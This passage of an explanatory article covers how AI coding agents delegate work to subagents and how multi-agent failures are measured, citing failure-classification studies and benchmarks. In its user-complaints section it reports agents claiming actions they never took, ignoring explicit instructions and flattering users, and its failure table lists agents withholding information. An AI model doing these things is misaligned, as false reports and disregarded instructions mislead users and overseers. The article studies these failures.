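# How agents that run code and launch subagents fail

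## How an agent runs code, launches subagents and keeps notes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, acting on a computer and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. The model on its own can only read and write text. A program around it, called the *scaffold* or *harness*, gives it tools, starts and stops it, and controls what it reads. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two agents that write software.

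For small requests, one model works in one conversation. By 2026, scaffolds for longer tasks often let the model run programs, start parallel copies of itself and save notes for later copies. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described an extreme case, in which the company Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The agents worked for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Willison compiled the browser and opened real web pages in it, which displayed with visible glitches.

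An arrangement like this can fail even when each copy of the model is competent. One copy's mistake can spread to the others, a copy can omit a requirement when it hands a job to another, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which copy did what. How these failures happen depends on ordinary details of how the system is built.

An *instance* is one run of a model with its own context. The *context* is the text that the instance can read when it chooses its next step. Its maximum length is counted in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter, on average, than an English word. Several instances may share the same model but have different contexts.

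A typical job might be to replace the database library in a company's service of 120 Python files. Every test must still pass, and the service must keep writing dates with the day before the month, as in 31/12/2026, because other programs read them in that format. The instance that receives the job starts four more instances, gives each of them 30 files, and records the state of the work in a progress file. An *orchestrator* is an instance that divides a task, starts other instances and combines their results. A *subagent* is an instance that another instance starts to do part of its task in a separate context.

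### The loop, and what changes when a tool runs code

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the basic cycle. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a call to read the file `orders.py`. The application executes the call and sends a second request that includes the output. The model then gives a final answer or makes another call. An agent is the result of running this cycle a few hundred times with a scaffold as the application.

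The model works on a file by writing text that another program acts on, and the result comes back as text. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, OpenAI runs the scaffold, which sends each tool call to a separate system called a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the customer may host. An instance's *transcript* is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results.

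Each result stays in the context, so the context grows as the agent works. If each file is about 3,000 tokens, which is a guess, reading the whole service once takes 360,000 tokens, not counting edits or test output. In March 2026, Willison put the usual upper limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and noted that benchmarks frequently report better results below 200,000. A single instance could fit the migration in its context, but its work may suffer at that length.

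A tool that runs arbitrary code can keep intermediate results out of the model's context. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model makes 20 separate lookups, and thousands of expense lines enter its context. Alternatively, the model can write one Python script that performs all 20 lookups in a loop, compares the totals with the budgets and prints the names of those who overspent. The lookup results go to the running script, and only the printed lines enter the context. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens at the same accuracy. On another benchmark, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, the method cost about 8 percent more and left scores unchanged. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an equivalent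 in JavaScript.

In the migration, a dozen lines of Python could count the uses of the old library in all 120 files and print one line per file. Another dozen could rewrite the simplest uses in every file. Each script appears in the transcript as a single tool call, although the second may have changed a hundred files.

Code can also start subagents. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a JavaScript program and the scaffold runs it. According to Anthropic's documentation, `agent()` starts one subagent, `parallel()` runs a set of them at the same time and waits for all of them, and `pipeline()` runs one for each item in a list. Anthropic suggests workflows for jobs such as a 500-file migration, and its *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* puts the scale at tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. An orchestrator normally decides turn by turn what to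 start next, and every result enters its context. In a workflow, the program controls the loop and branches and stores the intermediate results, so the orchestrator's context receives only the final answer. If a subagent hits an error it cannot recover from, `agent()` returns an empty value, and Anthropic's sample program discards the empty values before it continues.

None of this strictly needs a special feature, because a coding agent is itself a program that a typed command can start. Willison once had six terminal windows open, each running the same Codex command on a different project. A script with a loop could have issued those six commands.

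### A subagent from brief to disposal

The orchestrator starts each subagent by writing it a *brief*, a set of instructions. The brief for the first group of files might include a list of the 30 files, the names of the two libraries, the date format, a requirement that the relevant tests pass and an instruction to return a list of changes.

The scaffold then starts a new instance with a fresh context. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, that context contains the brief, a system prompt (standing instructions for this type of subagent) and some details of the environment, such as the working folder. Most subagents also receive the project's instruction files, named CLAUDE.md, and a snapshot from Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The context does not include the orchestrator's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. Anything the user told the orchestrator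 about dates therefore reaches the subagent only through the brief or a file.

The subagent then runs the same loop as any other instance. It opens files, edits them, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. This might take a hundred tool calls, all of which stay in the subagent's own context and transcript. When the subagent finishes, it sends back a *report*, usually a short summary such as "30 files converted, tests pass, two helper functions renamed."

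The divide between the two contexts is the *delegation boundary*. Only the brief, the report and any shared files cross it. (Many scaffolds also let the orchestrator message a subagent mid-task, which in effect adds to the brief.) The shared files are part of the *shared state*, which is every file, database, account or service that more than one instance can read or change. In the migration, all five instances work in one folder and run their tests against one test database, so both are shared state.

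A subagent ends after it reports, and the next one starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the earlier one's history. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and the orchestrator can reopen most types of finished subagent with their full history. Claude Code also offers forks, which are subagents that inherit the entire conversation so far and therefore need a much shorter brief. Anthropic recommends using a fork when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful.

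Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes subagents from "teammates", which keep running across many assignments and build up familiarity with their part of the code. Its example of teammates is a codebase migration, but the four workers in the example here are subagents, each with one bounded job.

### Calls that wait and calls that do not

An orchestrator can start a subagent and wait, doing nothing until the report arrives. This is a synchronous call, and it suits a job whose result the next step needs. The alternative is an *asynchronous call*, which returns at once, so that the caller goes on working and receives the result later. What returns at once is a handle, a label by which the caller can ask about the job:

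```
report = run_and_wait(brief_0)          # synchronous: nothing else happens meanwhile

handle = start(brief_1)                 # asynchronous: launch, get a handle at once
write_note("group 1 started")
read_docs("new database library")       # the orchestrator goes on working
result = check(handle)                  # nothing yet, which is normal
run_tests("date format")
result = wait(handle, limit="30 min")   # the late result arrives here...
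if result is None:                      # ...or the limit passes first
    write_note("group 1: no report yet")
```

The last two lines matter because a timeout ends only the waiting, and the subagent may still be working on its files. OpenAI's Agents API guide, *Multi-agent*, says similarly of the company's own tools that an action that creates or waits for a subagent can complete before the subagent finishes its task.

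Real systems differ mainly in how the late result comes back. In OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, the application, not OpenAI, runs the job and sends the output in a later request, with the original call's identifier so that the model can match the two. Claude Code delivers a subagent's report as a notification in a later turn. For voice and video applications, Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* tells programmers to pass a slow request, such as a flight search, to a background worker, because waiting ten seconds for it in the main loop would freeze the connection.

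Time limits vary too. A script that calls a tool from inside Anthropic's sandbox times out after about four minutes without an answer. In a Codex batch job, the scaffold starts one subagent, or worker, for each row of a spreadsheet file. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default limit of 30 minutes per worker. A worker that exits without a result leaves an error in its row.

### Notes and compaction

Contexts fill up and subagents end, so anything that must outlast them has to sit somewhere else. *Notes* are text that an instance saves outside its context for itself or later instances to read. The progress file in the migration is a set of notes, and early on it might look like this:

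```
Goal: 120 files to the new library. All tests pass. Dates stay day/month/year.
Group 1 (files 1-30):    started 10:02
Group 2 (files 31-60):   started 10:02
Group 3 (files 61-90):   started 10:03
Group 4 (files 91-120):  started 10:03
```

Claude Code lets a user give a type of subagent its own memory folder. Each new subagent of that type gets the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's main file in its prompt, whichever comes first. The subagent can also edit the folder, and Anthropic suggests asking it at the end of a task to save what it learned. The orchestrator's automatic notes do not load into an ordinary subagent.

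*Compaction* replaces the older part of a context with a summary to free space. Suppose the orchestrator's context has reached 180,000 tokens. The scaffold might condense the oldest 150,000 into a summary of 5,000, which leaves 35,000 in the context. The user's original words about the date format are still in the transcript on disk, but the instance now sees them only if it opens that file or the summary repeats them. In Claude Code, compaction starts automatically as a context fills, both in the main conversation and in subagents, and the subagent's transcript records when it happened.

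An instance chooses when to write a note and how to word it, and the file then stays unchanged until something edits it. Compaction, by contrast, happens when space runs short, and it covers whatever is oldest.

### What coding agents offer in late 2026

Claude Code, Codex and OpenAI's general programming interface, the Responses API, all let one instance start others, though their defaults differ considerably. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide for the Responses API, lists six actions instances can take: create a subagent, queue a message for one, assign it more work, wait for an update, interrupt it, and list all the agents with their status.

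| | Subagents at once, by default | Layers of subagents, by default | What triggers delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 20 | 3 | The model's own choice, or the user's request |
| Codex | 6 | 1 | The user's request, or project instructions that call for it |
| Responses API | 3 | No fixed limit | The model's own choice, once a developer enables the feature |

OpenAI at first had Codex start subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Its later guidance also allows delegation when a project's instruction files call for it. In the related product ChatGPT Work, the highest setting, Ultra, lets the model delegate suitable work without being asked. OpenAI advises against raising the depth limit in Codex without a specific need, because a broadly worded instruction to delegate can then repeat at each layer of subagents.

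The limits in the table apply to how many subagents work at one time, and a Claude Code session set to plan workflows automatically is exempt from Claude Code's limit. Neither Claude Code nor the Responses API caps the total number of subagents in a run.

In OpenAI's Agents API, the orchestrator and its subagents share one filesystem. In Claude Code, they share the working folder by default, but a user can give a subagent a *worktree*, a separate copy of the project that Git manages.

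### Why people build this way, and the price

Developers mention limited context most often as the reason to use subagents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that must look up orders while diagnosing a technical fault. Each lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the context, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. If a subagent does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. In the migration, each subagent reads about 90,000 tokens of code, and the orchestrator reads four short reports.

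An agent can also launch subagents to follow separate lines of inquiry, such as four possible causes of a bug, so that the dead ends of one don't clutter the context of another.

The evidence that subagents save time is mixed. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a Claude Code session with four parallel subagents, three of which took about twelve, seven and five and a half minutes. Running them in parallel meant waiting twelve minutes instead of about twenty-five. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) quotes a much larger saving from Anthropic, up to 90 percent of the research time on complex queries. But Anthropic also says that systems with several agents often take longer overall than a single agent, and that the main gain is thoroughness. These claims are compatible because the baselines differ. Garg compares parallel work with the same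 work done in sequence, whereas a single agent would usually do less work in total.

In Anthropic's testing, systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. If one instance could do the migration with 2 million tokens, the orchestrator and its four subagents would use between 6 and 20 million. Anthropic attributes the overhead to repeating the same material in several contexts, exchanging messages to coordinate, and writing summaries when agents hand work over. If all four subagents must read the same 20,000 tokens of shared code, that repetition alone adds 60,000 tokens. Anthropic does not list the tasks behind its range, so it is a rule of thumb, but Epoch AI's figure of 3.75 times for Anthropic's research product falls inside it. Whether the extra tokens improve the result depends on the task.

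Delegation can also fill up the orchestrator's context, even though it is meant to save space there. In Garg's session, the orchestrator checked on a running subagent, and the tool returned the full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context. A second status check did the same. A subagent's own work uses tokens once, but those two transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn.

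## Telling a failure of the scaffold from a failure of the model

Suppose the database migration finishes, every test passes, and a week later someone notices that eleven files write dates with the month first. The orchestrator may have left the date format out of one brief, so the subagent used the new library's default. Or the model may misunderstand one of the library's formatting functions and would have misused it however the work was organised. Improving the briefs or no longer dividing the job would help in the first case but not in the second.

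A *scaffold failure* is a failed run of a job that the same model, with the same tools and the same budget, would have completed in one context. If the model would have failed there too, the run is a *model failure*. The budget is whatever limits the work, usually a number of tokens. (A lone instance has a scaffold too, so the name is slightly loose. It refers to what dividing the work among several contexts adds.)

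Models choose their words with some randomness, so the same instance can succeed at a job once and fail the next time. Whether it "would have completed" the job therefore has to be expressed as a success rate. Suppose a developer runs the migration 100 times each way, and the lone instance succeeds 70 times while the orchestrator with four subagents succeeds 50 times. The lone instance failed only 30 times, so model failures can account for at most 30 of the team's 50 failures, and at least 20 must be scaffold failures. The number could be higher, even all 50, if dividing the work also let the team succeed in some runs where the lone instance would have failed. The gap in success rates gives only the minimum number of scaffold failures and doesn't identify which runs they were.

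### Where the definition gets difficult

Some jobs don't fit in one context. If the service had 1,200 files instead of 120, reading it once would take 3.6 million tokens, more than three times the usual maximum. A lone instance would fail, so under the definition no failure of the team could count as a scaffold failure, even one caused by a careless brief. The baseline therefore has to change. It could be a lone instance that can compact its context and keep notes, or a different team, such as one whose briefs all state the date format. Either works, as long as whoever makes the comparison says which baseline they used.

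Failures caused by a model's poor briefs are harder to classify. The orchestrator is an instance of the model, so an omission in its brief looks like the model's fault. It still counts as a scaffold failure, because a lone instance would have had no brief to write. But a better model in the same scaffold might have written a complete brief, so replacing the model could also fix the problem. The definition identifies a condition without which the run would have succeeded, but changing something else may be the easiest fix.

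A scaffold is good or bad only for a particular model. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. They had to reconsider the resets when they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic cites this as a case where a scaffold's assumption about a model's weakness can become outdated when the model improves.

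Token budgets cause the most confusion in practice, because a team usually uses several times as many tokens as a single agent. If a team with 12 million tokens beats a single agent with 2 million, the extra tokens may explain the difference. If both get 2 million, the team has to divide them among its members and use some for briefs and reports. The equal-budget comparison matters to a developer with a fixed sum to spend, but one who needs the best possible result by the evening may care more about the unequal comparison, because a single agent often can't make good use of six times the tokens. People who disagree about subagents sometimes have different comparisons in mind.

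### What labels on transcripts can tell us

Running every job both ways is expensive, so many researchers have instead read transcripts of failed runs and labelled what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a scheme for classifying failures that later studies have built on. Six experts read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems. They started without a list of expected failures and ended with 14 failure modes in three categories. The full dataset has 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, on programming, mathematics and general tasks.

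| Category | Share of failures | Modes, with their shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
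| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Cemri and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with κ = 0.88. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts. Two people who marked nearly every failure mode "absent" would agree most of the time, even without reading the transcripts.

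In the paper, OpenAI's o1 model, used as an automatic annotator, agreed with the human experts on 94 percent of labels, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74 percent, which is what two raters would reach if each ticked a mode at random in about 15 percent of transcripts. At the same level of chance agreement, a κ of 0.88 would mean the human annotators agreed on about 97 percent of labels.

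An agreement of 0.88 is high, but it comes from three annotators who labelled only 15 transcripts, five at a time. They discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions after each round, and 0.88 is the average for the final rounds. A further round on two systems not used to build the scheme gave 0.79. The o1 annotator, which then labelled the whole dataset, had missed 23 percent of the failures the experts marked, and 17 percent of the failures it marked were ones the experts had not.

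Agreement on a label also doesn't establish a cause. Two annotators can agree that an agent repeated a step without knowing whether the model would have repeated it alone. The three most common failure modes in the table are repeating steps, acting against its own reasoning and failing to notice that it has finished, and a model working alone can do all three. Only ignoring another agent and withholding information require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3 percent of the total.

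Cemri and colleagues provide better evidence that organisation matters. They made two changes to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the last word contributed to a 9.4 percent rise in task success, with the same model (GPT-4o) and the same user requests. Adding a check of the program against the task's overall purpose raised success by 15.6 percent. These experiments compare one scaffold with another, so they do not show how GPT-4o would have done alone.

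Another result in the paper suggests that its category names don't reliably identify the cause of a failure. On programming tasks in a system called MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39 percent fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The design was the same for both, so the model must have contributed. Cemri and colleagues list the underlying model's limits as a possible cause of disobeyed requirements, though they expect that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes.

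The models in the dataset, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small CodeLlama, are all far less capable than those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems fail in each way. The failure modes are less dated, because an agent that can't see another agent's context may still guess wrongly about what the other knows, however capable both are. MAST therefore remains useful as a checklist for reading a transcript.

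### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent did a job in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups, a scheme they call MANDATE. A classifier built on GPT-5.1 then found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. When checked against human labels, 95 percent of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of all failures.

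The largest category, at 15.4 percent, is continuing to run without making progress. One user's agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounts for 13.0 percent, departing from the expected course of the work for 11.5 percent, and reporting actions the agent never took for 10.3 percent.

Only 42 of the failures, or 0.6 percent, concern subagents directly, such as an agent that started unnecessary ones or gave them too many permissions. Subagents may cause a larger share, because the user usually sees only one agent and one final answer. If an orchestrator leaves the date format out of a subagent's brief, for example, the user will complain that the agent ignored an instruction. Mittal and colleagues excluded pure capability failures, such as a coding problem that the agent could not solve, but the remaining failures still include both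 scaffold and model failures.

The counts also don't measure how often users meet each failure. Mittal and colleagues showed each of 73 experienced users written scenarios from five categories and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure. Participants also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which suggests that complaints underrepresent some of the worst ones.

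Within those 18 months, complaints about failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of the monthly total, while complaints about wasted resources and bad stopping decisions rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them larger tasks, which gave the models more chances to waste time and money. If so, even a complete record of complaints would reflect what people attempt as well as how agents fail.

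### The same model alone and in a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came much closer to the comparison in the definition. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, and changed only the arrangement. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
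- Centralized: an orchestrator and its subagents, as in the migration.
- Decentralized: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

Four benchmarks with nine models and five arrangements make 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks add 80, for a total of 260. Those two had eight models each because Anthropic had retired one.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Relative change, worst to best team |
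| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −70% to −39% |
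| Workbench | Common business tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −11% to +6% |

The last column gives relative changes. The best result, +80.8 percent, is the orchestrator's rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent on financial analysis. The worst, −70.0 percent, is the independent team's fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent on PlanCraft. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 percent, but hardly any of the individual changes were close to that.

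The transcripts suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. On financial analysis, one agent could cover regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations. A lone agent worked through the sources in sequence and covered fewer of them.

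PlanCraft also gives a measured minimum for scaffold failures. The orchestrator and its subagents failed about 72 of every 100 tasks and the lone agent 43, so at least 29 of the 72 were scaffold failures. The budgets were small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, and a team has to use some of those tokens for messages. The minimum may therefore not apply to a very different setting, such as a migration with a budget of millions of tokens.

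### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the 260 configurations that predicts each one's success rate from measured quantities. Two of its terms matter here. The number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, has a coefficient of 0.040. The number of agents multiplied by the single agent's success rate has a coefficient of −0.236. The predicted effect of adding agents is then proportional to

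0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. Below that the formula predicts that more agents will help, and above it that they will hurt.

The exact figure deserves little weight because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying that coefficient alone over its interval moves the crossing point from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it. The −0.236 also loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for the fact that all 260 configurations come from six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate by itself most clearly remains significant, but its coefficient is positive and, taken alone, mainly reflects that teams also score higher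 on tasks that a single agent finds easy.

The threshold worked well as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted the effect of adding agents for 15 of 16 combinations of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, though this is not a fully independent test because those benchmarks also went into the final regression. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

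A single agent averaged below 45 percent on three benchmarks. Teams did far better on one of them and at most slightly better on the other two. On Workbench, the single agent averaged 63 percent, and the debating team still scored 6 percent higher.

The formula as a whole predicts success rates only moderately well. On configurations that Kim and colleagues had held out of the fitting, it explained 37.3 percent of the variation in the results (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0 percent. The extra measurements, such as how many messages agents exchange and how much of their work overlaps, therefore improved the prediction very little.

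Choosing an arrangement is easier than predicting a score. The full formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a formula that used only the model's capability. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted its success rates poorly.

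The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more than a year old. If the threshold holds even roughly, better models will make teams unnecessary for many tasks where they used to help. But developers will also try harder tasks, on which a single agent will again score low.

### Where a job comes apart

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks at the structure of a task by treating a run as a graph in which each step is a point. An arrow, or edge, goes from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one's result. A *bridge edge* is one whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected pieces.

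In six steps of the migration, the instance (1) finds the uses of the old library, (2) reads about their replacements, (3) writes a conversion table, (4) converts one file, (5) runs the tests and (6) fixes what failed.

```
1 ---> 2 ---> 3 ===> 4 ---> 5 ---> 6
|             ^      |             ^
+-------------+      +-------------+
```

The double arrow from 3 to 4 is the only bridge, since removing any other edge leaves its two ends connected by another route. A subagent could take over steps 4 to 6 with only the conversion table in its brief.

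Splitting at a bridge saves context. Suppose every step adds one unit of text. A lone instance carries nothing at step 1, one unit at step 2 and so on up to five at step 6, for a total of 15. If a subagent takes the last three steps, the first instance carries 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 units. The subagent carries 3 units of its own history, plus one unit for the conversion table at each of its three steps. The total falls from 15 to 9. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge never increases this total, provided the whole graph is known in advance. The calculation leaves out the overhead of starting a subagent and any duplicated work.

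Now suppose step 6 also needs a detail from the documentation that the first instance read in step 2. The graph gains an edge from 2 to 6, so two edges connect the halves and neither is a bridge. A subagent given only the conversion table would lack that detail. In practice nobody knows at the start whether step 6 will need it, so an orchestrator that delegates is predicting where the bridges are.

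Yuan and colleagues tested three existing team methods and their own, SAIGE. SAIGE starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, and its subagents can look up other results when they need them. All the methods ran on the Codex scaffold with at most four agents. The table gives the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Three existing team methods | SAIGE |
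| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a whole code library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On both coding benchmarks the single agent beat all three existing methods. On the other two, most of the team methods did better than the single agent, and SAIGE did best. GPT-5.6 Luna gave much the same pattern. When Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards, they found more bridges in the research and everyday tasks and fewer in the coding tasks, where late steps often depend on several much earlier ones. (Their abstract says that subagents suit "sparse bridge-edge structures", which is easy to misread. The dependencies are sparse in such tasks, and the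 bridges are more numerous.)

The best number of agents also fits this account. Tasks in AgentIF-OneDay have 2.82 bridges on average, which would cut each task into nearly four pieces, and SAIGE scored highest, at 71.8, with a limit of four agents. With a limit of six, it scored 64.0 and used almost twice as many input tokens.

Too few agents can also cause failures. In the low-scoring runs on research and everyday tasks, single agents more often stopped before finishing, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the amount of text built up in the context. On the coding tasks, teams more often ended in deadlock, with agents waiting on each other. In one case, two agents had to build the game Doom for a simulated computer. The orchestration left out one dependency, from the simulated machine's memory layout to the build settings, and the agents kept rebuilding and testing without changing the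 setting that mattered.

These results do not fit well with the 45 percent threshold, because the single agent scored above 50 on both benchmarks where teams helped. These two benchmarks award partial credit, so the scores are not quite comparable, but they suggest that the structure of a task can matter more than its difficulty.

Teams did terribly on the short PlanCraft crafting sequences that Kim and colleagues tested, even though a strict chain should in theory split perfectly. Each step needs only the one before it, so every edge is a bridge. The teams probably failed because splitting a three-step task saves almost no context but takes as much coordination as splitting a longer one. A split at a bridge is safe, but the pieces must also be large enough to justify the extra work of a brief and a report.

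The main weakness in the bridge explanation is that Yuan and colleagues found the bridges after the runs, by judging which steps depended on which. Coding tasks differ from research tasks in many other ways. A stronger test would add or remove a dependency in a single task and see whether the advantage moved from the single agent to the team.

### The case for many agents

Searching software for security holes is among the easiest kinds of work to divide between agents, because an agent that misses one bug doesn't spoil another agent's search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search by 45 agents through 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were both new and valid. For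 comparison, Anthropic's researchers also ran agents independently, each assigned a part of the code.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones used 6.5 million, so they found about 9.9 and 3.2 vulnerabilities per million tokens, respectively. The coordinated agents also searched outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents, and found roughly half of their 266 vulnerabilities there. If only those inside the core directories are counted, the coordinated agents found about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

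So the difference of almost thirteen to one mostly reflects more tokens and a wider search. The wider search was partly the coordinated agents' achievement, since they could search wherever they expected to find bugs, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The instructions may also have contributed, since they gave the independent agents no permission to search so widely. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the larger search missed 9 of the 21 that the smaller one found.

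Both sides of this experiment used many instances, so it provides little evidence about how one agent compares with many. It does show that a large group can keep producing results at a steady rate over 27 million tokens, on a job far too big for a single context. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a fantasy game, a task in which each agent's work depends on the others'. The games were poor however the researchers organised the agents, though the researchers attributed this partly to the models' taste in games.

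The evidence for smaller teams is more modest. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by 2.8 percent over the best single-agent runs. In March 2026 Anthropic described a different reason to divide a job. After better prompts and scaffolds had stopped improving Claude's work on complete applications, an engineer there separated the agent that builds the application from an agent that evaluates it. The purpose of the second context was to provide a fresh judgement rather than to save time or space.

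### Folding subagents back in

Anthropic's advice changed in emphasis in October 2026, when its *Building agents*, by Diane Sarkis, recommended that companies consider merging many of their subagents into the main agent. In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with "skills" often gave better results than a team of subagents, and often cost less and responded faster. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent loads only when a task calls for it, so the agent gets specialist knowledge without a second context. An agent with skills also often did better than one enormous prompt containing everything.

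Anthropic's advice concerns a pattern common in large companies, where each department builds its own subagent until the software resembles the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent and found it hard to keep their tone consistent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the advice, lists two further problems from the same article: details are lost at each handover, and each team tests its own part while nobody measures the final result. One customer measured roughly twice the speed after the change.

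This experience is useful but weak evidence, because the customers are anonymous and the main comparison is reported without scores. A company that rebuilds an untidy system will probably fix other things too, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the number of contexts. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams of agents gain little where one agent already does well.

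Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations: when a growing context measurably harms the single agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel in contexts that nobody needs afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The 120-file migration might meet the first two. It may already be too long for one agent to handle well in a single context, and once an instance has written down the conversion table and the date rule, most files depend on little else. The exceptions are files that share helper functions, because a subagent that renames a shared function creates a dependency that wasn't in any brief. The developer could test whether subagents help by converting the same 20 files several times with a single agent and several times with subagents, using the same number of tokens, and counting the errors.

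## How one instance's mistake spreads, and when it is caught

When several instances share a job, one mistake can do more damage than its size suggests. People often describe this as errors "adding up", but three different things can happen:

- *Compounding* is the fall in a job's chance of success as the number of steps that must all be right increases.
- *Propagation* occurs when a later instance builds on an earlier instance's error.
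- *Correlation* is the tendency of instances of one model to make the same mistakes.

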